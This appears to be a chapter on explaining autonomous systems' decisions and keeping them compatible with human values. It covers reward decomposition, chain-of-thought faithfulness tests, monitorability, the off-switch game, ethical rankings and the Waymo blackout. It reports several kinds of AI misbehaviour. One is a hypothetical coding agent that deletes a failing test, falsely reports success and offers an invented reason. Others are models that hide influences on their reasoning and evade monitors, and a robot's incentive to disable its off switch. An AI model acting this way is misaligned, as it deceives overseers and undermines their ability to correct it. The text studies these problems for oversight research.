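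Contrastive questions are even harder to answer. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, point out that the policy alone can't answer them because they concern something that didn't happen. The policy selects the left turn, but it may not predict what would have followed a right turn.

### Where the reasons can come from

Developers can put an explicit decision layer above the learned components, train the policy so that its reasons stay separate, or fit an explanation to an existing policy.

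Luckcuck and colleagues' rover has an explicit layer, the BDI agent that decides where it goes. Somebody has to write the agent's plans, and the system gives up any better choices that a learned policy might have found. The agent can't explain what the learned software beneath it does, such as why the steering swerved between two waypoints. This approach suits tasks with a few important choices that people can name, such as whether to enter a room, but it is much less suitable for keeping a drone steady in gusts.

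To train the policy to keep its reasons separate, developers have to choose before training starts which considerations will count as reasons. Anyone who already has a finished policy may have to train it again. The extra structure can also make training slower or the policy worse.

Fitting a second, simpler model to a learned policy provides explanations without changing the policy, and may be the only option for a company that bought its controller from somebody else. But the explanations can be wrong wherever the simpler model differs from the policy. Suppose the simpler model contains the rule that a drone turns back when its battery falls below 30%, and this is correct for 95 flights in 100. People mostly ask about behaviour that surprised them, so many of their questions may be about the other five flights.

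### Splitting the reward into parts

A reward often combines several considerations. The drone might gain points for a quick delivery and for the battery charge it has left at the end, and lose points for flying near people. Ordinary training adds these together and learns only the expected total. In reward decomposition, which Juozapaitis and colleagues used to explain reinforcement learning in 2019, the system learns a separate expected total for each consideration:

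Q(s, a) = Q<sub>time</sub>(s, a) + Q<sub>battery</sub>(s, a) + Q<sub>people</sub>(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the drone takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy. The following invented scores are for two routes to the same address.

| | Time | Battery | Distance from people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 8 | 3 | −6 | 5 |
| Route B | 5 | 2 | −1 | 6 |
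| B minus A | −3 | −1 | +5 | +1 |

The drone takes route B because its advantage of 5 on distance from people outweighs its disadvantages of 3 on time and 1 on battery, which total 4. The explanation in words could be "Route B is slower and uses a little more battery, but it stays further from people."

The explanation can stay short even when there are many considerations, because it needs only the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. If route B had also scored one point better on noise, the drone would not need to mention noise, because distance from people is enough to decide the choice.

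These scores also help people predict what the drone would do in other situations, which they couldn't do from the totals of 5 and 6 alone. If nobody were outdoors and both routes scored 0 for people, route A would win by 11 to 7. If fewer people were under route A and its penalty shrank from −6 to −4, it would win by 7 to 6.

The explanation is faithful only if the drone chooses its route by adding up these scores. If another network makes the choice and the scores are calculated alongside it, they are a fitted explanation and may not match what the drone does. The scores also need explaining, since the drone might have mistaken a row of scarecrows for a crowd when it calculated the −6.

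Reward decomposition also shows how much delivery time the developers chose to trade for a given distance from people. A resident under the route may disagree with that choice, and the explanation gives them something specific to dispute. But the explanation covers only the factors included in the reward, so it would omit nesting birds if the developers had not included them.

### A causal model of the agent's actions

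Reward scores identify the consideration that decided the choice, but Madumal and colleagues' method also explains how the action was supposed to bring about the result, which the scores leave out. Their main example is an agent that learned to play a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players construct buildings, raise an army and attack. The agent had four actions, and nine variables described the state of the game.

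1. A person draws a graph of which variables influence which, and through what action. In the game, the number of supply depots affects the size of the army, which affects how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys.
2. While the agent trains, the software uses records of its play to estimate the size of each influence.
3. To answer a "why" question, the explainer follows the graph from the action to the reward and reports the first and last links, leaving out those between.
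4. To answer a "why not" question, it does the same for the rejected action, using the estimates to simulate the results, and reports only the differences.

In one example, a person asks why the agent didn't build barracks. The answer is that building a supply depot and having more depots was more desirable, because the goal was to destroy more enemy units and buildings. The agent had one depot at the time, and the causal model's conditions for choosing barracks included having three.

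The policy doesn't use this graph to choose actions, so the explanation could be wrong. Madumal and colleagues therefore tested how often the causal model could predict the agent's next action. It was right about 95% of the time in StarCraft, but only 57% of the time for a simulated two-legged walker, whose continuous movements the method can't represent accurately. In four other test problems, the best results were between about 70% and 86%. A model that can't predict an agent's actions is a poor basis for explaining them. Even when the predictions are accurate, the explanation may be wrong, because different reasons can lead to the same action.

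They also tested the explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. Everyone watched five short clips of the agent playing. One group received no explanations, and another was told only which variables an action was likely to increase. The third received a shorter version of the causal explanations, and the fourth a more detailed one. Participants then watched eight more clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one and a wrong prediction earned none, so someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16.

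| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal, shorter | 10.9 |
| Causal, more detailed | 10.2 |
| Variables only | 9.0 |
| None | 8.5 |

The shorter causal explanations led to significantly better predictions than no explanation or the list of variables. The detailed version was not significantly better than no explanation. In half of the clips, the agent's behaviour was new to the participants, but they could work it out by combining explanations they had already seen. They did only slightly worse on these clips. This is some evidence that knowing a system's reasons helps people judge new cases, which the argument for explanation depends on. However, the gain was modest, and the game had only four possible actions.

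Better predictions did not lead to significantly more trust. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent, or that the agent may not be a trustworthy player, in which case participants were right not to trust it more.

The method also needs someone who knows the causes well enough to draw the graph. That is feasible for nine variables in a game, but much harder for a robot in a nursing home.

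### Explanations that cross modules

Most autonomous machines combine several kinds of software, and a single decision may depend on all of them. In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff gives the example of a self-driving car that has hit a pedestrian. One module senses the surroundings and controls the car, another applies rules to common situations, and a third plans what to do in unusual ones. The planner's first priority is to avoid harming pedestrians, then to avoid damaging vehicles with people in them, and then to avoid damaging empty vehicles and property.

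An investigator asks the car why it didn't stop. It answers that another car was close behind and that it couldn't perform any other manoeuvre. The investigator asks further questions and discovers that the image-processing module had not recognised the pedestrian as human, because the packages they were carrying obscured them.

A faithful explanation from the planner alone could still mislead the investigator. The planner's priorities were right, but it had no information that the obstacle in front was a person. The explanation would show that the planner gave priority to the car behind over an obstacle, so the investigator might conclude that its priorities were wrong.

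Winikoff proposes giving each module its own recorder and explainer, suited to how that module works. The user asks questions through a single interface, which passes them on. The user can question each part of an answer separately, and any part that depends on another module includes a link to it. In this case, the planner's answer would link the belief that the obstacle wasn't a person to the image-processing module. That module's explainer could then highlight the parts of the picture that most influenced the classification, or run the module again on altered versions of the picture. If the module recognised the pedestrian once the packages were removed, the investigator would have good evidence that the packages had caused the misclassification.

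An interface can find the right module for a "why" question if the software tags each action with the module that chose it. But an action the car didn't take, such as a lane change, has no tag, so the recorders would have to save the rejected options, or the explainers would have to rerun the modules to find out how the car could have chosen it. Saving everything takes a lot of storage, and investigators would also need to know that nobody had altered the records. Winikoff leaves these as research questions and reports no working system, so it is unclear how well this tagging and recording would work in a real car.

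### Three accounts from a language-model agent

An agent that uses a language model can answer questions in fluent sentences, but it may still need a separate explainer. The model is also a learned policy, so its sentences are part of the behaviour that needs explaining.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a program that fails one of its tests. The agent deletes the test and reports that everything now passes. The user could consult three accounts of what happened:

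- The log of actions shows that the agent ran the tests, opened a file and deleted it.
- The written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, is text that the model produced before it acted. It might include the sentence "Removing this test would make the whole suite pass."
- The explanation given afterwards is what the model replies when the user asks why it deleted the test. It might reply that the test was out of date.

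A log written by the software around the model doesn't depend on the model's description of itself. It is good evidence of what the agent did, but the user has to infer why, and a non-expert may be unable to follow the log.

An explanation that a language-model agent gives after acting can't have caused the action. When asked why it acted, the model generates a likely answer from the text in its context. If that text includes its earlier reasoning, the model can repeat or summarise that reasoning. Otherwise, it has to infer a reason from the record of its actions, much as an outsider would. For example, an agent might explain that it deleted a software test because the test was out of date. The test may have been out of date even if the agent deleted it for a different reason.

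An agent's written reasoning comes before its action and becomes part of the model's input as it produces the next words, so it can affect what the agent does. Researchers can test whether it did by altering the reasoning. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut short Claude models' reasoning, added mistakes to it and observed whether the answers changed. Debrief similarly removed facts from a simulated pilot's situation. The reasoning's influence varied considerably between tasks, so writing reasons down first doesn't show that a model acted on them.

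### The hint test

Researchers can also plant a cause and see whether the model mentions it. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues, did this with six kinds of hint. The test works as follows:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question and chooses B.
2. The researchers ask the same question again, but add a hint that the answer is C. For example, they might say that a professor believes it is C.
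3. If the model now chooses C, they conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. They read the model's reasoning. It counts as faithful if it acknowledges the hint, and as unfaithful if it presents C as the result of working through the question.

According to Young, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length and detail are not reliable signs of faithfulness. Chen and colleagues also found that when reinforcement learning led models to use the hints more, the models acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

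The test isn't conclusive in any single case, because a model sometimes changes its answer for other reasons. It also covers only one cause, so a model might acknowledge the professor's opinion but misdescribe everything else that affected its answer.

Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 70% of these. This rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not strongly related to model size.

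DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its acknowledgement rate rose from 39% to 75%, but this doesn't show that models became more honest. Young attributes the rise partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and says that the model may also have been updated. When he classified the same responses with an alternative method, a keyword search followed by a panel of three language models, DeepSeek-R1's rate was almost 95%. He didn't check either method against cases classified by people. The percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure faithfulness, so a buyer shouldn't compare figures from different studies.

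The differences between hints are more informative, because Young used the same procedure for all of them. Models acknowledged a hint 79% of the time when it claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answers, 54% when it gave a professor's opinion, and 36% when it claimed that the model itself had given that answer in an earlier conversation. This last result could matter for agents on long tasks, which often work from their own earlier conclusions. If one of those conclusions is wrong, the reasoning may not show how much the agent relied on it.

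*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions, with no hints added. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different arguments. For example, it might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when the rivers are swapped. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

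### What reaches the user

Many products show users an answer but hide most or all of the reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint and searched the reasoning and the answers separately for words connected with the hint.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
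| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who saw only the answer would therefore have missed the hint in about two-thirds of cases. This share varied greatly between models. None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B included the words, although its reasoning did in 93% of cases. Qwen3.5-27B included the words in its reasoning but not in its answer in about 20% of cases.

These figures are approximate because the search terms included ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which can appear in reasoning that has nothing to do with a hint. A short answer also leaves out most of the reasoning, so an omission doesn't prove concealment. Young suggests that training could cause the omissions, because a reward that depends only on whether the answer is correct gives a model no incentive to mention what influenced it. A company that wants users to know about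 such influences has to show them more than the answer.

### Whether the reasoning will stay readable

Reasoning that is sometimes unfaithful can still help people catch bad behaviour. If the coding agent writes that it will delete a test to make the suite pass, a person or another program can stop it, even if the rest of its reasoning is incomplete. *Monitorability* is how well an observer can tell from the available evidence what a model is doing or about to do. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025) recommended investing in monitoring models' reasoning alongside other safety methods. They acknowledged that it misses some misbehaviour, and warned that developers could weaken it by how they build their models.

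In March 2026, the evidence was fairly encouraging. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study by OpenAI and several universities that tested whether models could follow instructions about what to write in their reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. A model that can't do this probably can't disguise its reasoning. Most succeeded less than 10% of the time, and GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in 0.3% of cases when the reasoning was 10,000 characters long.

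Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra stated that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Under adversarial conditions, it could sometimes evade the company's monitors. These findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI had instructed the model to avoid detection. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. The results make an innocent-looking chain of thought weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, although they don't show that Astra hides its reasons in ordinary use. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways of checking models that go beyond reading their reasoning.

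Astra's design caused further concern because it uses *looped Transformers*, which pass information through the same layers of a network repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work without producing text. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning.

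OpenAI's later research suggests that the decline may continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and his colleagues studied how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they control what they write. Models that were better at predicting text did better without written reasoning, as did models with certain designs. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control. But the March study had found that one form of reinforcement learning greatly reduced it, so the effect of training seems to depend on how developers do it. The researchers consider the two abilities imperfect indicators of monitorability, but they expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi reports that OpenAI found a later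 model, GPT-6.2 Astra, harder to monitor than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

### What a user may infer

How much an explanation tells us about a decision depends on how it was produced. "I kept away from the people" is strong evidence of why the drone chose its route if the sentence was generated from the scores that decided the route, but weak evidence if a language model wrote it after the flight.

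| Source of the account | What the user may infer | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit decision layer | Which beliefs and goals led to the choice | Whether the beliefs were true, and how the learned parts carried out the choice |
| Separate reward scores that decided the action | Which consideration decided it, and what change in the scores would reverse it | Whether the scores were accurate |
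| Fitted causal model | How actions of this kind usually serve the goal | Whether this action had that cause |
| Written reasoning | That a worrying reason is worth investigating | Whether a reason that isn't mentioned had an influence |
| Explanation given afterwards | What to check next | Whether any of it is true |
| Log of actions | What the system did, and in what order | Why it did it |

A user can often test a doubtful explanation by changing the supposed reason and running the task again. If the coding agent's explanation was that the test was out of date, the user can clearly mark the test as current in a copy of the program and give the agent that copy. The user should repeat this several times with and without the mark, because a language model's behaviour can vary between identical runs. If the agent deletes the test just as often when it is marked as current, the test's age probably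 wasn't the reason.

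## Keeping decisions acceptable to people in situations nobody foresaw

A system can faithfully explain a bad decision. The definition of an autonomous intelligent system also requires its decisions to be compatible with human values in unforeseen circumstances. Researchers use "human-compatible" in at least three senses, and a system that meets one may fail another.

### Three meanings of "human-compatible"

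In the narrowest sense, a decision is human-compatible if it obeys norms that people have stated, such as traffic law or a nursing home's rules. Stated norms are public, and engineers can often test whether a system follows them, for example whether the nuclear store's rover keeps the required distance from the drums. But norms can conflict, and sometimes people expect each other to break them. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, point out that a human pilot will disregard the Rules of the Air, aviation's equivalent of traffic law, to save lives. In such a case, an aircraft that always obeyed the rules would behave worse than the pilot.

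One way to enforce norms is to add a program that vetoes any plan that breaks one. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) credits the roboticist Ronald Arkin with introducing this idea, which he named an "ethical governor". But if every available plan breaks a norm, the veto leaves the system with no plan, and a system flying an aircraft still needs one.

A second approach ranks ethical principles by how bad it is to violate them. The system may violate a principle only if every alternative is worse. This approach always produces an answer, and people can read the ranking and object to it. However, somebody has to choose the order, and a simple ranking can't show how much of one thing is worth giving up for another.

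In the third sense, a human-compatible system is uncertain about what people want. It treats their instructions, choices and objections as evidence, and it has a reason to consult them when the evidence is unclear. Stuart Russell argued for this approach in *Human Compatible* (2019). Such a system can deal with wishes that nobody wrote down, but people's behaviour is an imperfect guide to what they want. Its decisions are also harder to check in advance because they depend on what it has inferred.

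Suppose a visitor leaves an unlabelled bottle of home-made cordial in the nursing home, and a resident asks the care robot to bring her a glass. The cordial might contain grapefruit, which interacts with some medicines. If the home had a norm against serving unlabelled food, the robot would refuse. If the robot ranked health above a resident's wishes, it would refuse however small the risk. A robot that was unsure what was best for her would weigh her pleasure against the risk, and might ask a carer.

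### What to do when no plan fits

These approaches can work together. Norms can govern normal operation, uncertainty can prompt the system to ask, and a ranking can decide when nobody is available. A reasonable order of decision is:

1. Detect that the situation is outside what the designers planned for.
2. Use a fallback, such as stopping or landing, to keep the risk low.
3. Ask a person, if there is time.
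4. If no fallback is safe and there is no time to ask, choose the least bad option.

Each step can fail. Dennis and colleagues' aircraft software detects trouble when it has no plan for its goal, or when a plan it has tried doesn't seem to be working. These signs are easy to program, but they don't cover cases where a plan appears to be working and is doing harm. For example, a care robot whose camera can't see a puddle will follow its usual plan and go through it. Developers can make detection more sensitive, but then more false alarms will interrupt the system's work and its supervisors.

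How well a fallback works depends on the designers' assumptions about where the system will use it. A robot that stops when uncertain is harmless in the middle of a lounge, but in a doorway during a fire it blocks the way out. Engineers call the state an automated vehicle should reach when it can't complete its journey a "minimal risk condition". The legal scholar Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, has argued for years that the standard needs a minimum requirement for what counts as one. He thinks a car that pauses in an active traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower class of automation. But continuing to move isn't always safer. In 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

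Asking a person fails if the connection is down, if everyone is busy, or if the person misunderstands the situation. Smith adds that the vehicle's software may reject everything the remote assistant recommends. Designers therefore have to decide in advance which of the software's rejections a person may override.

The last step depends on which options the system can find, how well it predicts their results, and how it compares them. Dennis and colleagues worked mainly on the comparison.

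### An aircraft with no brakes

A 2013 paper describes Ethan, a programming language for BDI agents that control unmanned aircraft. Ethan's ordinary plans follow the Rules of the Air, and the researchers assume they are ethical. If no ordinary plan is left, the agent requests new ones from a separate planner. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical concerns it might violate, and the agent uses a ranking of those concerns to choose a plan.

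In one scenario, the aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. There are runway lights on both sides, and a member of the airport staff has strayed into the area on the right. The ranking for this phase of flight, from least to most serious, is:

1. damaging the unmanned aircraft itself
2. hitting airport equipment
3. hitting a person
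4. hitting a manned aircraft.

The planner suggests three routes.

| Route | What it puts at risk | Most serious rank |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | The aircraft itself (1) and the runway lights (2) | 2 |
| Turn right | The aircraft itself (1) and a person (3) | 3 |
| Continue straight on | A manned aircraft (4) | 4 |

The agent compares the most serious concern that each route puts at risk, so it turns left, even though turning left endangers two things and going straight endangers only one. If two plans are equally bad at the highest rank, the agent compares the number of concerns at the next rank down, and so on. Plans that match at every rank count as equally ethical.

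The ranking depends on the situation. Dennis and colleagues' general list puts people first, then animals, then the aircraft itself, then other property. But during line-up, the runway lights rank above the aircraft. When another aircraft approaches head-on, the ranking treats a collision as worse than breaking the Rules of the Air, so the agent can break those rules to avoid a crash, as a human pilot would.

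The agent could also explain its left turn faithfully, by naming the person and the manned aircraft that the other routes put at risk.

### What the researchers proved

The researchers tested the agent with model checking, in which a program explores every possible run of a model of the system to see whether a stated property always holds. They verified that the agent violates a principle only when no more ethical plan is available. They returned to the system in a 2016 article, and *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) reports that verifying four properties in that work took four days.

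*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) illustrates its method with a robot that tries to keep a person away from danger. The researchers ranked the robot's possible tasks by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which require a robot to protect humans first, then obey them, then protect itself. They tested the decision software on every possible combination of rankings for two or three tasks. In every combination where the robot chose a task that violated the third law, all the alternatives violated the first or second.

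A proof like this covers every case in the model, including situations that the designers never imagined, provided that the planner can describe them in terms of the ranked concerns. But it is a proof about how the agent chooses between labelled plans, and much can go wrong elsewhere:

- **The options.** The planner may miss the best one. In the aircraft study it was a stand-in with routes written in advance for each scenario, so the study did not test whether a real planner would find good routes in time.
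- **The labels.** If the planner doesn't notice the person on the right, it will label that route as safe for people.
- **The execution.** The agent may choose to turn left while the aircraft skids straight on. Fisher made this point in a talk, saying that verifying the agent shows what the system tries to do and why, not what it does.
- **The ranking.** The agent can follow a bad ranking perfectly.

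Dennis and colleagues also compare plans only by which concerns they risk violating, not by how likely or severe the violations would be. If one route has a 90% chance of hitting a person, and another has a 1% chance but will also break a runway light, the two are equal at the rank for harming people. The agent then compares them at the next rank down and takes the first route because it spares the light. A proof that the agent follows the ranking would not reveal this problem, since the agent would be following it correctly.

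The numbers that rank outcomes by seriousness can also be wrong. In the paper's code for the brake failure, they run in the opposite order from the text, with 1 for hitting a manned aircraft and 4 for damaging the unmanned one. The paper treats lower numbers as less serious, so an agent following this code would drive straight at the manned aircraft. This is probably a slip in the printed listing, because the paper reports that the agent turned left, and its ranks for the other scenario are correct. The error still shows why someone needs to check the outcome as well as the logic.

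*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) warns that systems will probably be harder to verify, by either proof or testing, if they learn new ethical principles. It also describes a complete proof as unrealistic for most complex systems.

### A smart home that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher argue that the ranking can still be wrong after the people affected have stated their priorities and approved the written result. They give an example from their own work.

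Researchers programmed a smart home to follow the principle of double effect, an idea from Catholic theology about actions that have both good and bad results. One of its conditions is that a bad result must not be the means to a good one. The home could switch on the lights and tell people to evacuate. The researchers gave the lights a value of −1, because they use electricity, and people's safety a value of +10.

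When a fire broke out at night in the simulated home, the system did not evacuate anyone. People needed the lights on to see their way out, but having the lights on counted as a bad result that was the means to a good one. The principle therefore ruled out switching them on, even though doing so would have produced a net benefit of 9.

Someone asked to approve this specification would probably find each part sensible: electricity has a cost, safety matters far more, and good ends don't justify bad means. Dennis and Fisher had missed the problem themselves, and the researchers who built the system could not agree on how to fix it.

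They conclude that developers should separately check whether the software correctly applies its ethical theory and whether the theory gives acceptable results in particular scenarios. An example of the second check is whether the home always evacuates people in a fire, by day or by night. This check would have caught the error, but like "what would you do if…?" questions, it only covers the scenarios that somebody thinks of.

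### Why asking can be worth more than acting

A system that is unsure what people want can ask them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when this is the best choice. It starts from the worry that a robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal after someone switches it off.

In their game, the robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a person, but it isn't certain what that is. It has three options:

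- It can act without giving the person a chance to stop it.
- It can switch itself off, which has a value of 0.
- It can announce what it plans to do and wait. The person then either allows the action or switches the robot off.

If the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, because the person allows the action if it is good and prevents it if it is bad, which is also the robot's objective. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The person's decision helps the robot in the same way that extra information helps anyone making a choice.

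The cordial example shows how much this can be worth. Suppose bringing the drink is worth +10 if it is harmless (probability 0.9) and −50 if it makes the resident ill (probability 0.1), while refusing is worth 0.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | | 0 |
| Bring the drink without asking | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 | 4 |
| Ask a carer who is always right | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 | 9 |

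Acting alone is better than refusing, so a robot with only those two options should bring the drink. But asking the carer is worth 5 points more than acting alone, because the carer prevents the harm that the drink would do in one case in ten.

### When the supervisor makes mistakes

Real carers are not always right. Let *e* be the probability that the carer gives the wrong answer, and assume it is the same for harmless and harmful drinks. The resident then gets a harmless drink with probability 0.9 × (1 − *e*) and a harmful one with probability 0.1 × *e*, so the value of asking is

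0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.1 × *e* × 50 = 9 − 14*e*.

This is more than 4 only if *e* is below 5/14, or about 0.36. A carer who guesses is wrong half the time, which makes asking worth 2, so the robot would do better to act alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a similar point about an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the toddler pressing it would be almost no evidence of whether the car was driving badly.

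If waiting for the carer's answer subtracts *c* points, asking is worth 9 − 14*e* − *c*. When the delay subtracts 2 points, asking is worthwhile only if the carer's error rate *e* is below about 0.21. When it subtracts 5 or more, asking isn't worthwhile even if the carer never makes a mistake.

The value of asking therefore depends on how well the supervisor understands the question. Suppose the robot sends "May I bring her the cordial?" and the carer, who knows nothing about the bottle, is wrong 30% of the time. If the delay subtracts 2 points, asking is worth 2.8, which is less than acting alone. If the robot instead sends "The cordial may contain grapefruit, and her new tablets interact with it", the carer knows to ring the visitor. If that reduces her error rate to 10%, asking is worth 5.6, or 4.6 if the delay from the call takes off another point.

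So an explanation can make a harmful supervisor useful, but only if it prevents enough mistakes to justify the time it takes. In this example, it has to lower the error rate by at least 0.07 for each extra point of delay. Experiments are needed to find out whether real explanations improve people's judgement.

It also matters which mistakes the supervisor makes. If a carer wrongly refuses a fraction *r* of harmless drinks and wrongly approves a fraction *m* of harmful ones, asking is worth 9 − 9*r* − 5*m* before accounting for delay. A carer who approves everything has *r* = 0 and *m* = 1, which gives 4, the same value as acting alone. Once the delay is included, asking this carer is worse than having no supervision. It may also do harm that the calculation leaves out, because the home will believe that somebody is checking.

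All of this assumes that the robot is as uncertain as it should be. If it wrongly estimated that the drink was 99% likely to be safe, it would calculate that a perfect judge would add only half a point, and it would not ask if the delay would lose 2 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a system will be difficult to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident. They also found that making a robot more willing to wait reduces its usefulness more sharply when it has more actions to choose from.

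The game is a simplified model, not a trial with real machines. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends it to any pattern of beliefs and human error, on the grounds that the original's assumptions about both are usually unrealistic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the game is also limited because the robot can learn what the person wants only from how they use the switch. With other sources of information, the robot might have a reason to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

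### Whose values count

The off-switch game has one person with one set of preferences, but the care robot's decisions affect several people who may disagree. The resident might think a day of illness is worth risking for a drink she loves and put the harm at −20, while her daughter might put it at −100. With the same probabilities, bringing the drink is worth 7 by the resident's values, so the robot should bring it, but −1 by her daughter's, so it should refuse.

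Even if the robot had complete information about what each of them wants, it could still have to choose between them. Asking the carer doesn't avoid the choice either, because her answer may reflect her own values or her fear of being blamed. A robot that learned from many such answers would gradually replace the residents' priorities with the carers'.

The same problem arises earlier, when people choose the rankings and norms. Dennis and Fisher note that different populations disagree about many ethical dilemmas, and that developers often respond by asking stakeholders for their priorities. Somebody still has to decide who the stakeholders are. The aircraft scenarios came from discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. Both know which situations are dangerous, but neither has special authority to decide how much risk to people on the ground is acceptable.

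Stated norms have the advantage that people have established ways to make and challenge them. A legislature or a nursing home's management can be wrong, but residents know whom to complain to. This is a good reason to use public norms for risks to other people, and to give more weight to an individual's own wishes when the risk is mainly to them. In the cordial case, the resident's view should probably prevail if she understands the risk. If she has dementia, the home needs to decide beforehand who speaks for her, because the robot can't work that out from her behaviour.

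### Waymo's robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The robotaxi company Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

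Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars had no notable problems at first, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual level. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96% of these the car drove on by itself. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had other causes, including ordinary congestion.

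*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effects on the city. It identifies 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of fire crews at two fires, one of them at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold.

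Incidents peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension stopped new rides but did not clear the cars already on the streets.

The city acknowledges that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, and it thinks many incidents went unreported. A summary of a later hearing by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, wrongly states that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That appears to be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area. The summary also reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's figures.

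Each car's caution was reasonable by itself. If a car is unsure about a junction and an assistant normally answers within seconds, waiting does little harm and may prevent a crash. But the power cut made many cars unsure at the same time. Suppose a company's assistants can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 arrive each minute, hardly any car waits. If 30 arrive, the queue grows by ten every minute, and after an hour a new request would have to wait half an hour. A delay that long does much more harm than the few seconds that made asking reasonable.

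The unforeseen circumstance was the number of requests, not the dark signals. A car could recognise a dark signal, but it could not tell from its own sensors that hundreds of others were also asking for help. Waymo wrote that it had set up its confirmation procedure "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days and was now adapting it to its current scale. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem seemed to be an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Smith suggests that poor management of the queue could have made the delays longer than a shortage of assistants would. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first.

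The delay often harmed people other than those the caution protected. Asking for confirmation reduced the risk of a collision at the junction, but the delay also affected the patient waiting for the ambulance, who had no part in the exchange between car and assistant. Counting only the passenger's lost time would have greatly underestimated the harm.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some of the checks. According to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*, the company has to choose between caution, which can obstruct traffic, and letting cars go through unlit junctions to keep traffic moving. Outsiders can't easily judge whether it has struck the right balance. At the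 hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it had for each car.

San Francisco wants regulators to require companies to have emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets and to test those plans in exercises with the city. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that there should also be backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Exercises seem especially useful here because a test of one car at one dark junction would have found nothing wrong.

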